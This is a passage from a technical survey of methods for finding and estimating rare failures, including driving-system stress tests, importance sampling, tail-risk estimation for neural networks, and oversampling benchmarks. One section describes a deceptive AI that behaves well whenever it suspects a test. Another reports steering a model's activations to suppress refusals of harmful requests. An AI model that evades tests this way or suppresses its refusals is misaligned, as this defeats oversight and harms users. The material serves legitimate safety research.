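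For the hardest intersection scenario, Wang and colleagues trained their diffusion model for about 16 hours on one graphics card. Afterwards, 21% of its disturbances caused collisions, compared with one in 690,000 random ones. They also scored each method from 0 to 1 on how much of the variety among the randomly found collisions it reproduced. When the other car came from the north, the cross-entropy method produced collisions in 1.3% of attempts and the diffusion model in 0.5%, but the diffusion model had the higher variety score (0.90 against 0.48). When the other car came from the west, the diffusion model's variety score was only 0.43.

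Searching over starting conditions alone can raise the failure rate only so far. In the van example, at most one drive in ten will fail, even if the simulator always includes the child. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by changing the probabilities of the situation and its outcome together. It multiplies the probability of each complete scenario by e^(βS), where the score S measures how much the scenario resembles a failure and β controls how strongly the score affects the probability. This makes failures more common if they tend to score higher than other scenarios. Because the factor is known, the importance weights are exact, but only relative to the diffusion model's distribution of traffic scenarios. The estimated risk will be wrong if that distribution is wrong.

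### Collisions in a commercial trucking system

Researchers had mostly tested these searches on simple academic driving programs. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied adaptive stress testing and diffusion sampling to the software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulated scenario, a vehicle cut in front of the truck while sensor noise distorted the truck's estimate of its position.

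The truck never collided in 2,000 random simulations. This is consistent with any collision rate up to about 0.15%, so it does not show how rare the failures are. After 1,000 training runs each, adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs and diffusion sampling in 3% of 300. When Warner and colleagues moved the cut-in point 5 metres closer or farther away, the adversary caused a collision in every run without further training.

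Diffusion sampling nevertheless found more useful failures in some respects. Its collisions were more varied and about as probable as ordinary random runs. Adaptive stress testing tended to repeat a single pattern of errors, and its collisions needed sensor noise that was much less probable, even though its reward favours probable noise. Four of the diffusion model's nine collisions were unavoidable because the truck could not have braked hard enough, and mistakes by the planning software caused the other five. An oracle of the kind Christiano described would label only those five as catastrophic.

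The 94.6% measures how effectively the search finds collisions. It isn't an estimate of highway risk, because Warner and colleagues took the noise from a specification of the worst sensors they would allow, not from measurements of the truck's real sensors. It also doesn't measure whether training on such collisions improves a driving system.

### Quality-diversity search

A search that looks only for the worst failure may keep testing situations similar to a failure it has already found. Quality-diversity search also looks for different kinds of failure. The developer first chooses some features by which failures should differ, such as the car's speed, the light and the type of road user. Ten speed ranges, three levels of light and five types of road user make a grid of 150 cells. The program keeps the most dangerous drive found so far in each cell.

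To make a new candidate, the program picks a drive from any filled cell, alters it and simulates the result. It compares the new drive only with the one already in the new drive's cell, and keeps the worse one. A mild collision with a cyclist at night therefore stays in its cell even if the program has found hundreds of worse collisions with pedestrians in daylight. The program can later alter that drive to find worse failures with cyclists. MAP-Elites, the best-known algorithm of this kind, works this way.

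The variety of the drives depends on which features the developer chooses. If the developer doesn't include road surface, a collision on ice and one on dry asphalt may fall in the same cell, which keeps only one of them. The grid also doesn't show how common each kind of drive is, because a cell holds one drive whether it covers one drive in ten or one in a billion. Training on all 150 drives equally will therefore give the model a distorted picture of the risks.

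### Using weaker agents to guide the search

All these methods need some signal that one drive is closer to failure than another. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues took that signal from earlier versions of the system they were testing. One system was a simulated humanoid trained to stay on its feet. After 300,000 training episodes, a typical humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Testing it on another 300,000 random episodes would still have had a 6.5% chance of revealing no falls.

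Early in training, however, the humanoid fell often. Uesato and colleagues used those falls to train a network that predicts the probability of failure from the starting position and the stage of training. To search for failures of the fully trained humanoid, they drew many random starting positions, simulated only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the humanoid fell. The median search took 33 episodes, about 3,100 times fewer than random testing. For a simulated racing car, the median was 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing.

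The search could work even with inaccurate predicted probabilities. If the predictor overstates every risk tenfold, the ranking of starting positions stays the same, and so does the search. Importance weights can correct the estimated failure rate, because the developer knows how likely the program was to choose each start. However, the search does require strong and weak agents to fail in similar situations. If training removes all the old failure modes and leaves a new one, the predictor will direct the search to the wrong starting positions. For the humanoid, replaying starts that had led to falls in training took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, so the predictor had learned more than a list of old failures.

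In *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022) repeated the test on a simulated car that had learned to brake. Over ten searches, random testing took 30,298 episodes on average to find a failure, and the predictor took 24. But the predictor's quality varied a lot between training runs. The controller did not improve steadily during training, so its earlier failures sometimes predicted its later ones poorly. A mixture of bell curves fitted to past failures needed only 6 episodes on average. The developer can also update this mixture with new failures or examples from experts.

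### Training on searched failures with importance weights

Importance weights can correct training as well as estimation. If the developer multiplies each drive's error by its weight, the average error over the searched drives equals, in expectation, the average error over real ones. In the van example, the 50 failures have a total weight of 0.001 and all 1,000 drives have a total weight of about 1,000, so the weighted base rate is about one in a million, which matches the true rate.

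Importance weighting also brings back the original problem, because failures worth one part in a million have almost no influence on training. But the model still trains on 50 different failures, whereas a random sample of 1,000 drives would almost certainly contain none. To increase their influence, the developer can multiply the weight of every failure by k and later divide the predicted odds by k, as with copied examples. This works because the importance weights restore the real mix of failures. As with copies, the weights may still have little effect on a large network.

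A few extreme weights can make the method unreliable. Suppose that ordinary drives, without a child or a van, also end in an unwarned collision once in a million, so the true failure probability is two in a million. In 1,000 searched drives, the developer has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of seeing one of these other failures. Although the estimate is correct on average over many repeated searches, a single search will therefore usually give about half the true probability. If one of these failures does appear, its weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 1,000 times the true probability.

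A common check is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². For 999 examples with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 1,000, it is about 4, so the 1,000 examples are about as informative as four equally weighted ones. But this check uses only the examples the search produced, so if the search never produces some failure mode, the estimated failure rate is too low and the weights don't reveal the problem. In theory, the search only needs to be able to produce every possible failure, and mixing in some ordinary random drives ensures this. But as the van example shows, there may be too few of these drives to contain the missing failure.

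Red-teaming usually provides no weights. A person who writes an attack on a chatbot can't state the probability of having written that message, so q(x) is unknown. Nobody knows how often real users will send it, so r(x) is unknown too. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that any red-teaming method can estimate probabilities if its user can compute the weights. They did this with an algorithm that builds attacks one word fragment at a time, for inputs drawn from simple known distributions. Attacks by human testers are still useful as training examples, but to get calibrated probabilities the developer has to refit the model's outputs on data from real use.

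### What a rough guess about catastrophes is worth

A theorem from 2016 shows how much a partly correct guess about where catastrophes lie can reduce the number of trials. It concerns a bandit problem, in which a learner tries out K policies with unknown payoffs. Each policy earns a reward between 0 and b, minus 1/τ for each catastrophe, where τ is the tolerated risk. The learner may cause catastrophes while it explores, as in Christiano's model, but must then choose a policy whose average payoff is within ε of the best.

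A standard guarantee requires a number of trials proportional to K(b + 1/τ)²/ε². If b = 1 and τ is one in a million, the squared term is about a trillion. The learner can instead measure rewards in ordinary situations and catastrophes in situations drawn from a guess about where each policy fails. It multiplies each penalty by its importance weight and caps the result at a(b + ε). The guess must give every situation at least 1/a of its true share of that policy's catastrophes, so a smaller a requires a better guess. The squared term then becomes (b + a(b + ε))², which is 144 if a = 10 and ε = 0.1.

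The cap does no harm if at least one policy is completely safe. A policy dangerous enough for the cap to apply loses at least b + ε on average. Since its reward is at most b, it scores at least ε below the safe policy, and the learner rejects it. The cap never applies to any other policy.

Simply testing the policy on situations drawn from the guess gives much of the benefit. If a policy fails anywhere, at least 1/a of the situations drawn from the guess will make it fail. With a = 10, 44 draws without a catastrophe are enough to be 99% confident that the policy is safe. Unlike this simpler procedure, the theorem also provides a way to trade small risks against reward.

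The condition on the guess must hold for every policy and every situation in which that policy fails. If the guess gives zero probability to a child behind a van, and some policy fails there, no value of *a* is large enough to meet the condition. The learner must also know how often each situation occurs in deployment.

### Estimating risks without finding a failure

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, argues that finding failures is the wrong basis for confidence in a powerful AI system. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* notes that users may try inputs no red team considered, and attackers may search harder than the developer did. A system that wants to cause harm might also behave well whenever it suspects a test. The alternative is to treat the red team as a random process that produces inputs, and to estimate its chance of finding a failure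 even if it has never found one.

Suppose a model behaves catastrophically only when 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which we can calculate without finding such an input. But if they always occur together, the probability is 1%, so the difficulty is knowing which features depend on each other.

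The Alignment Research Center argues that even rough risk estimates could expose a deceptive system. Such a system would occasionally mistake a test for the real world, whereas a harmless one would almost never carry out a complex catastrophic plan by accident. The deceptive system's risk would therefore be much higher, though still tiny. Estimating it requires a reliable detector of catastrophic actions, which the group does not yet know how to build. The group also acknowledges that its methods had not beaten importance sampling in experiments.

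Wu and Hilton ran such experiments on three small language models, using random text from eight simple distributions. They estimated how often a model would choose a particular token, or word fragment, as the most likely next one. They used 4.3 billion samples to measure the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, but each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. Their best method without a search recorded the model's internal activations and split each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combined every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method did better than random sampling but worse than importance sampling.

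Search cannot find every failure. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate because the codes behave like random numbers.

The ranking also depends on how one scores the estimates. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's results using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, left out this adjustment and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. They also applied multilevel splitting to the model's activations instead of its text. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting was the most accurate method on two of the three models and tied for most accurate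 on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method scored best because it tended to overestimate, which may be the better error for catastrophes.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses no samples. It calculates from a network's weights how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer. For probabilities of about two in a million, the typical error was under 30%, with about as much computation as 5,700 random samples would take. That many samples would almost always contain no such event. However, the networks had random weights, and the method has no good guarantees for trained ones. If it could be extended to trained networks, a developer could train a model to lower the calculated probability of a catastrophe that no one had observed.

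Importance sampling already works for full-size language models if the prompt is fixed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it gave its single most likely answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. To estimate such rates, Angell and colleagues altered the model's activations to make it less likely to refuse, sampled answers from the altered version, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. They chose the strength of the alteration with the cross-entropy method. This approach needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than random sampling.

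The weights can be computed here because a language model assigns a probability to every answer it could give. This requires access to the model's internals, and the weights apply only to answers, not to the requests that users will send. This limitation matters because rewording a request can change the risk enormously. For one request to Phi-4, rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Random sampling could not check the lower figure, but it confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates quickly produced harmful answers.

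To estimate the risk of a deployment from the risks of single requests, a developer needs the share s of requests whose risk exceeds some limit. If n requests are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds it is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. When no test request exceeds the limit, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates s by extending the trend among the riskiest test requests. These forecasts worked well, but a rival method that moderately underestimated the extremes greatly misjudged how often they occur. Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst risk accurately, after randomly splitting one collection of reworded requests into a test set and a simulated deployment. Such forecasts do not account for the requests real users may send that are unlike any in the test.

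## Benchmarks on tables and patient records

A hospital can't rerun an admission to see what would have made the patient die, so developers who work with patient records and other tables mostly copy their rare cases or interpolate between them. Nearly all tests of SMOTE use such data. In November 2026, Intharah and colleagues audited 76 papers from this literature and ran their own benchmarks. The results depend heavily on how one measures success.

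### What the measures reward

Some measures depend on the decision threshold, which most software sets at 50%. Recall is the share of failures that trigger an alarm, and specificity is the share of ordinary cases that don't. G-mean is the square root of recall times specificity. Precision is the share of alarms that are real failures, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

Two other measures, ROC-AUC and PR-AUC, depend only on how the model ranks the cases. ROC-AUC is the probability that the model scores a random failure above a random ordinary case. PR-AUC is roughly the average precision as the threshold falls and the model catches more failures. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for an ordinary case), so lower is better.

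For the idealised warning model with two bell curves, balancing the training data raises G-mean from about 0.01 to 0.84. ROC-AUC stays at 0.92 because balancing does not change how the model ranks the drives. After balancing, only about one alarm in 1,900 is real, which G-mean does not measure.

### What inventors report about their own methods

Of the audited papers, 29 report scores for both a new method and plain SMOTE on each data set. The new method won 1,102 of these comparisons, lost 293 and tied 100, so it won 79.0% of those that weren't ties. Of 69 studies that proposed a method, 68 concluded that theirs was the best overall. The exception was the only one of the 69 with a preregistered protocol.

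Much of this success may come from how the inventors ran their tests. In 35 of 71 empirical studies, they chose the method's settings or the amount of resampling using results on the test data. One method was the best of 294 configurations, while SMOTE was tried in two. New methods won at least 75% of decided comparisons on ROC-AUC, G-mean, F1 and recall, but only 57% (62 of 109) on precision. None of the 71 studies measured calibration.

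Intharah and colleagues then tested nine simple variants against SMOTE on 42 prediction tasks. They used random forests, which average many decision trees, and gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. No variant's median ROC-AUC or PR-AUC differed from SMOTE's by more than 0.002.

In the published comparisons, new variants beat SMOTE more often on data whose rare examples lay among ordinary ones, which hints at a real advantage. Catastrophes that begin like ordinary situations might produce such data, but the analysis was exploratory and mostly covered small tables.

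### SMOTE against no resampling

The larger benchmark covered 110 tables and six kinds of model, from single decision trees to gradient boosting. SMOTE could run on 106 of the tables, giving 636 table-model pairs.

| Measure | Depends on the threshold? | Pairs in which SMOTE beat no resampling |
|---|---|---|
| G-mean | Yes | 83.5% |
| F1 | Yes | 61.8% |
| ROC-AUC | No | 49.7% |
| PR-AUC | No | 34.3% |

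SMOTE also made the Brier score worse in 470 of the 636 pairs. Resampling would produce this pattern if it mostly moved the decision threshold. To test that explanation, Intharah and colleagues left the training data alone and chose the threshold that gave the highest G-mean within the training set. With random forests and gradient boosting, this beat SMOTE's G-mean by a median of about 0.04 and left the probabilities unchanged.

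Plain copying did about as well as interpolation with SMOTE, with median ROC-AUC and PR-AUC within 0.004 of SMOTE's for both kinds of model. Class weights did not differ significantly from SMOTE on any of the four measures tested. For these models, copying examples added little beyond what a better threshold achieved, and interpolating them instead made little further difference.

However, medians can hide gains on particular data. The researchers grouped the 42 tasks by source into 31 families, and SMOTE could run in 30 of them. With gradient boosting, SMOTE raised PR-AUC by more than 0.01 in ten families and lowered it by more than 0.01 in five. A developer with enough held-out failures to measure such a difference could reasonably try SMOTE.

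### Why an earlier benchmark found larger gains

In 2019, György Kovács published a comparison of 85 oversampling methods on 104 tables. According to Intharah and colleagues, average scores were higher with SMOTE than without oversampling for all four kinds of model and all four measures. ROC-AUC rose from 0.857 to 0.900 for support vector machines and from 0.812 to 0.881 for decision trees. The best of the 85 methods scored at most 0.009 higher than SMOTE.

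Moving a finished model's threshold can't change its ROC-AUC, so these gains need another explanation. They may arise partly because a fully grown decision tree gives nearly every case a score of 0 or 1. The tree's ROC-AUC then depends on where it draws a single boundary, so balancing can improve ROC-AUC in much the same way as it improves G-mean. This would not explain the gain for support vector machines.

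Results also depend on which models are tested. Kovács tested nearest neighbours, support vector machines, single trees and simple neural networks, but not strong tree ensembles, class weights or a tuned threshold. In *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022) compared weak and strong models and concluded that balancing helped only the weak ones.

Sakho and colleagues, whose theorems on SMOTE appear above, also compared ten rebalancing strategies, including deep generative models, on 13 tables. On most tables, strong models did about as well without rebalancing. But when they made the rare class artificially rarer, bringing the data closer to the rarity of real catastrophes, one of their modified versions of SMOTE gave promising results.

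SMOTE harmed the strongest model in the 2026 tests, TabPFN-3.5. Its developers trained it in advance on many synthetic tables, so it can make predictions for a new table without further training. Across 38 tasks, adding SMOTE's points lowered its ROC-AUC by a median of 0.017 and its PR-AUC by 0.032. Gains with weak models are therefore poor evidence that SMOTE will help a strong one.

### Calibration in patient records

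Doctors often need the probability itself, because they treat a 2% risk differently from a 20% risk. *The Harm of Class Imbalance Corrections for Risk Prediction Models* (van den Goorbergh et al., 2022) tested logistic regression after copying rare cases, SMOTE, and undersampling, which discards ordinary cases. All three methods made the model strongly overestimate risk, and none raised ROC-AUC. They did improve the balance between recall and specificity, but moving the classification threshold improved it just as much.

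Carriero and colleagues (2025) extended the simulations to several machine-learning algorithms. In every scenario, models trained without a correction were calibrated as well as or better than models trained with one. Yang and colleagues (2024) built 1,566 prediction models from four health databases and tested them on data from other databases. Copying and undersampling generally made the predicted risks too high without improving how well the models ranked patients by risk.

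Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) tested these methods on ten clinical data sets covering 605,842 patients in *Tipping the Balance*. They invited the developers of several published models to retrain them, changing only the class balance. The outcomes ranged from diabetes to death in intensive care, with prevalence from 1.9% to 34.9%. Each method balanced the training data one to one, while the test data kept the natural rate. The median ROC-AUC fell by 0.002 with copying and by 0.01 with SMOTE, and undersampling made no significant difference. The median Brier score worsened, rising by 0.029 to 0.080.

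One of their models illustrates the odds formula with data from real patients. It predicts coronary artery disease, which 11.1% of the patients had. Balancing by copying multiplies the odds by 8, so it should raise the logarithm of the predicted odds by 2.08. The calibration intercept measures this kind of error, and is zero when the average predicted risk is correct and negative when it is too high. After balancing, the intercept fell from 0.05 to −2.08, while ROC-AUC stayed at 0.76. The Brier score rose from 0.089 to 0.201, about twice the score from predicting the average risk of 11.1% for every patient.

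Flexible models reacted less predictably. A random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care had a Brier score of 0.016 without resampling and 0.017 with copies of the rare cases, although balancing had multiplied the odds of low blood sugar in the training data by about 53. Forests can fit nearly every training case, so the copies may have had little influence for the same reason that the effect of weighting examples fades in large networks. Undersampling worsened the Brier score to 0.118. It raised ROC-AUC from 0.88 to 0.91, the only clear gain in ranking in the study, but lowered PR-AUC from 0.22 to 0.19.

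Oversampling does not always harm calibration. Intharah and colleagues searched the medical database PubMed for studies that compared calibration with and without oversampling. Of 14 such studies, oversampling worsened calibration in nine, did no harm in four and had mixed results in one.

### Can recalibration repair the damage?

Recalibration adjusts a model's scores to match the frequencies in held-out data with the natural base rate. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, while isotonic regression can fit a curve of any shape, provided it never falls. Carriero and colleagues found that recalibration could not always repair the damage from resampling, but Liu found that a single recalibration step was enough for tree ensembles on five public tables.

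Liu measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed rates across ten equal-width bands of predictions. The error was 0.052 without resampling, 0.064 with copying, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 with undersampling. Platt scaling reduced SMOTE's error to 0.021.

Both findings can be right, because recalibration can change the scale of the scores but can't correct the ranking of cases. In one diabetes model that Andersen and colleagues tested, SMOTE reduced ROC-AUC from 0.84 to 0.73, and no curve fitted to the new scores could recover that loss. The effect of uniform copying is easier to correct if it has only multiplied the odds, as it did in the coronary model.

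Liu's measure can also give poor models good scores when failures are rare. A warning model that gave every drive in the fleet a risk of 0.01% would be useless, yet its expected calibration error would be zero. If a model rated some drives at 0.01% and others at 5%, they would all fall in the lowest band, so overestimates for one group could cancel underestimates for the other.

Recalibration also needs failure examples held out from training. Liu's rarest class had 34 examples, and the procedure set aside 30% of the training data for recalibration, which left about eight of them for fitting the recalibration curve. The same split would leave the fleet with six collisions for fitting the curve and 14 for training.

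Liu did not recalibrate the models trained without SMOTE, so the experiment can't show whether resampling followed by recalibration beats recalibration alone. After Platt scaling, the SMOTE models gave better probabilities than the original models but ranked cases slightly worse, with a PR-AUC of 0.593 compared with 0.606.

On the table with the rarest class, where ordinary cases outnumbered rare ones 70 to 1, undersampling raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this to the size of the training set, about 50 examples, because another model trained on about 50 examples did equally badly. But that model's training set was also balanced one to one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a small training set from that of a false base rate.

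### Copies that leak into the test set

The order of the steps matters as much as the choice of method. The fleet's developer has to split the data first and resample only the training part. If the developer copies each collision 100 times and then sets aside a random tenth of the data for testing, practically every collision in the test set will also be in the training set, so a model that has memorised the 20 recordings will look almost perfect. SMOTE leaks test data in a similar way if it is applied before the split, because some training points will lie on a line that ends at a test case.

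Research on preterm birth shows how much this mistake can matter. *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (Vandewiele et al., 2021) identified more than 20 studies that reported near-perfect predictions. The scores fell sharply when Vandewiele and colleagues split the data before oversampling. The original tests had largely measured whether the models could recognise cases related to their training data.

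The mistake is still common. Intharah and colleagues drew a random sample of papers that apply resampling to practical problems and examined the full text of 110. In 46, the researchers resampled the whole data set before splitting it, and in another 23 they did not report which step came first. After adjusting for the number of papers published in each period, Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of applications have this flaw, with a 95% interval from 26% to 48%.

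Many papers also report results on resampled test data, which greatly inflates precision. If the idealised warning model were trained on balanced data, 84% of its alarms would be real on a balanced test set, but only about 0.05% would be real at the fleet's base rate.

### Do synthetic failures resemble real ones?

A classifier's score is only indirect evidence about the examples it learned from. In *Stop Oversampling for Class Imbalance Learning*, Hassanat, Tarawneh and colleagues (2022) checked the synthetic examples directly. They hid some ordinary cases in three real data sets and applied more than 70 oversampling methods to the rest. They then put the hidden cases back and checked whether each synthetic "failure" was more similar to a real failure or to an ordinary case.

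All the methods produced supposed failures that were more likely to be ordinary cases than failures. For the fleet, this would be like inventing a collision with almost the same readings as a recorded drive that ended safely. Hassanat and colleagues concluded by recommending against oversampling in real applications.

That conclusion goes further than the test supports, because real failures also often lie among ordinary cases. In the tables whose difficulty Intharah and colleagues could measure, a median of 57% of the rare examples were borderline cases or outliers, judged by their nearest neighbours. A synthetic failure close to an ordinary case may therefore be wrong, or it may correctly represent a failure that is hard to recognise. One could tell these apart by comparing the synthetic examples with real failures that the generator had not seen. The test does show that a "failure" label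 on an interpolated point needs checking, but only 6 of the 71 audited studies examined their resampled data directly.

### One generator for each kind of machine failure

Synthetic examples can be wrong because they mix failure modes, as when SMOTE interpolates between a rear-end and a pedestrian collision. In *Breaking the Homogeneity Assumption*, Lazanas and Kampouropoulos (2026) tried to avoid this with generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to make examples that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. They trained separate generators for heat, power, overstrain and tool-wear failures in a simulated factory data set of 10,000 rows, of which 3.4% were failures.

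They then trained a random forest on each version of the data and tested it on 1,500 rows, 51 of which were failures. The counts below are calculated from the published recall and precision.

| Training method | Failures caught | False alarms | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class weights, no new examples | 30 | 0 | 0.835 |
| Undersampling | 47 | 171 | 0.724 |
| SMOTE | 40 | 36 | 0.752 |
| One generator for all failures | 44 | 45 | 0.825 |
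| One generator for each kind | 45 | 34 | 0.857 |

Separate generators had the highest PR-AUC but caught only one more failure than the single generator, a difference that chance could easily produce with one test split and 51 failures. With a support vector machine in place of the forest, separate generators scored 0.735 and SMOTE 0.733. Lazanas and Kampouropoulos tuned the generators extensively and left SMOTE at its default settings, which favours the generators.

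The comparison with class weights is closer than the number of failures caught suggests. The class-weighted forest raised no false alarms, so a lower threshold might have caught many of the 21 failures it missed. Its PR-AUC was only 0.022 below the best result and well above SMOTE's.

Training a separate generator for each failure mode is sensible, but each generator needs examples of its mode. The factory's training set contained about 240 failures, or about 60 of each kind on average. The fleet has only two recordings of pedestrian collisions, so a generator trained on them would have little to learn from. The method also requires someone to name the failure modes in advance.

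### How far these data are from catastrophes

Rarity is the most obvious difference. Low blood sugar, the rarest outcome in the ten clinical data sets, occurred in 1.85% of measurements, making it 185 times as common as the fleet's collisions. The most unbalanced of the 42 tasks in the SMOTE review had 971 ordinary cases for each rare one, so its rare cases were still about ten times as common as the fleet's collisions. SMOTE could not run on four of the 110 tables in the larger benchmark because the training data contained five or fewer rare examples, and a developer with two pedestrian collisions would have the same problem.

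The tables are also small and simple. Half of the data sets whose row counts the audited papers report have 800 rows or fewer, and half of those with reported feature counts have nine features or fewer. A recorded drive may contain thousands of measurements, and SMOTE's theoretical guarantees are weakest in high dimensions. Intharah and colleagues also ran their benchmark on five tables with at least 100 features. SMOTE raised G-mean in 24 of 30 table-model pairs but PR-AUC in only nine.

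The standard measures also reveal little about the consequences of a mistake. G-mean gives recall and specificity equal weight, whether a missed case means a lost customer or a death. Only two of the 71 audited studies measured the consequences of errors. In a 2026 study of more than 1.8 million surgical patients, Roesler and colleagues calculated net benefit, which is the gain from correct alarms minus a penalty for false ones. The model trained on the natural class balance had the highest net benefit. Intharah and colleagues examined the full text of 110 applications and found none that reported results from deployment.

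These benchmarks usually test models by cross-validation, which draws the test failures from the same collection as the training failures. This can show that a model has memorised individual cases, provided no copies of them have leaked into the test set, but not how the model would handle a kind of failure missing from the whole collection, such as the child behind the van.

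## Experiments on repeated examples in language models

A large language model can memorise a text after training on it a few dozen times, so copied failure examples might make it overfit. A fair test must hold the amount of training fixed. A model trained on 400 examples 16 times each takes 16 times as many steps as one trained on them once, and the extra steps alone could change the result. It should be compared with a model trained for the same number of steps on 6,400 different examples.

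Most experiments on repeated examples teach models skills or facts, not how to avoid catastrophes. Keeman and Keeman's safety judge, which learned from copied failures, is closest to the fleet's problem.

### A few solutions repeated, or many seen once

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (February 2026), Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues found that training repeatedly on a few examples can work much better than training once on many. They fine-tuned Olmo3-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on step-by-step solutions that another model, Qwen3-8B, wrote for mathematics problems, and tested it on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. After 6,400 updates, a model that had seen 6,400 solutions once each scored 10.6%, one that had seen 400 solutions 16 times each scored 26.1%, and one that had seen 200 solutions 32 times each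 scored 24.5%.

The pattern also held when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B itself on a broader set of examples. With 51,200 updates in each run, it scored 15.0% after one pass over 51,200 examples and 37.6% after 16 passes over 3,200. The researchers had chosen the learning rate using single-pass runs, so it was not tuned to favour repetition. But further repetition lowered some models' scores. After 128 passes over 400 examples, Qwen3-8B's score fell to 30.4%, and the smaller Qwen3-4B scored 12.4%, down from a peak of 29.1%.

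Much of the gain came from the model learning to finish its answers, since an unfinished answer counts as wrong. Olmo3-7B reached the end of 24% of its answers before running out of space after a single pass, and about 89% after 32 passes. Training on solutions that ended in a wrong answer worked about as well as training on correct ones. After 16 passes, the model scored 40.0% on one mathematics competition when trained on wrong solutions and 37.3% when trained on correct ones. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition may bring out abilities the model already has instead of teaching new ones.

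The models overfit by the usual measure, since their loss on held-out solutions rose even as their test scores improved. They also became more confident in predictions that differed from those solutions. This hardly matters if only the final answer counts, but a warning model whose held-out loss rose in the same way would give worse probabilities, even if it still ranked the drives well.

### What happens to a drilled skill in later training

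Kopiczko and colleagues tested their models' reasoning right after fine-tuning, but developers often train a model again for another purpose. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, September 2026) examines what happens when they do. Sheikh trained three copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems, so the training taught it no new mathematics. One copy was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once each. The third was trained on the same 579 problems as often as the first, but with a different solution almost every time. All three copies received 140 updates.

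Sheikh then trained each model on unrelated data. The mildest test in the table was one pass over 8,544 examples of everyday instructions. The two stress tests were shorter but used three times the learning rate. One used the same kind of instructions, and the other used puzzles answered without any reasoning. The table gives the percentage of held-out mathematics problems each model solved.

| Stage | Same solutions repeated | Solutions seen once | New solution at each visit |
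|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 95.4 | 94.6 | 94.6 |
| After one pass of instructions | 86.0 | 94.8 | 95.0 |
| After the instruction stress test | 59.3 | 94.7 | 94.9 |
| After the bare-answer stress test | 22.5 | 94.8 | 94.2 |

The third model was trained on as few problems as the first but was not harmed, so the damage came from repeating the same texts. The damage also appeared in further runs, in two other models and with solutions from a stronger model, but its size varied greatly. Under the instruction stress test, repetition made the 9-billion-parameter model lose an additional 12.6 to 61.1 percentage points, depending on the run and the set of problems. Showing each solution about three times did not harm this model, but it was enough to harm the two other models in one of the stress tests.

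The later training had suppressed the skill without erasing it. After the instruction stress test, five updates on 160 new mathematics examples closed 98% of the gap between the drilled model and the once-trained one. In a milder later stage, making the original solutions 6.25% of each batch prevented most of the extra loss, cutting it from 13.1 points to 1.1. Sheikh used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, so the results might differ when a developer updates the whole network.

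A developer has to notice the damage before repairing it, and noticing it is harder when failures are rare. The fleet's held-out set contains two collisions on average, too few to show a fall in detection from 95% to 86%.

Repetition did worse when the skill was new. Sheikh trained the model to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7 within a fixed length, which it could almost never do beforehand. With the same number of updates, the model trained on repeated solutions solved 37.9% of new problems, against 66.3% for the model trained on each solution once. This fits the idea that repetition is better at bringing out an existing ability than at teaching a new one.

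### How many repetitions a model tolerates

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained small, 150-million-parameter models on general web text and then on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. In fine-tuning, they could repeat this data up to 64 times before the loss on held-out text from the same subject began to rise. The limit was 32 when the data came at the end of the original training run. Older formulas had predicted that extra repetitions would bring diminishing gains but never raise the loss.

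*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that each further pass does more damage than the one before, and that the damage grows faster for larger models and smaller sets of unique text. These findings are a reason not to treat 64 as a safe number, especially for a large model with 20 failure examples, where both conditions apply.

Kotha and Liang also found that mixing general text into fine-tuning improved performance on the special subject. At best, it helped as much as having 1.87 times the data on that subject. Ordinary examples may therefore help a model learn from copied ones.

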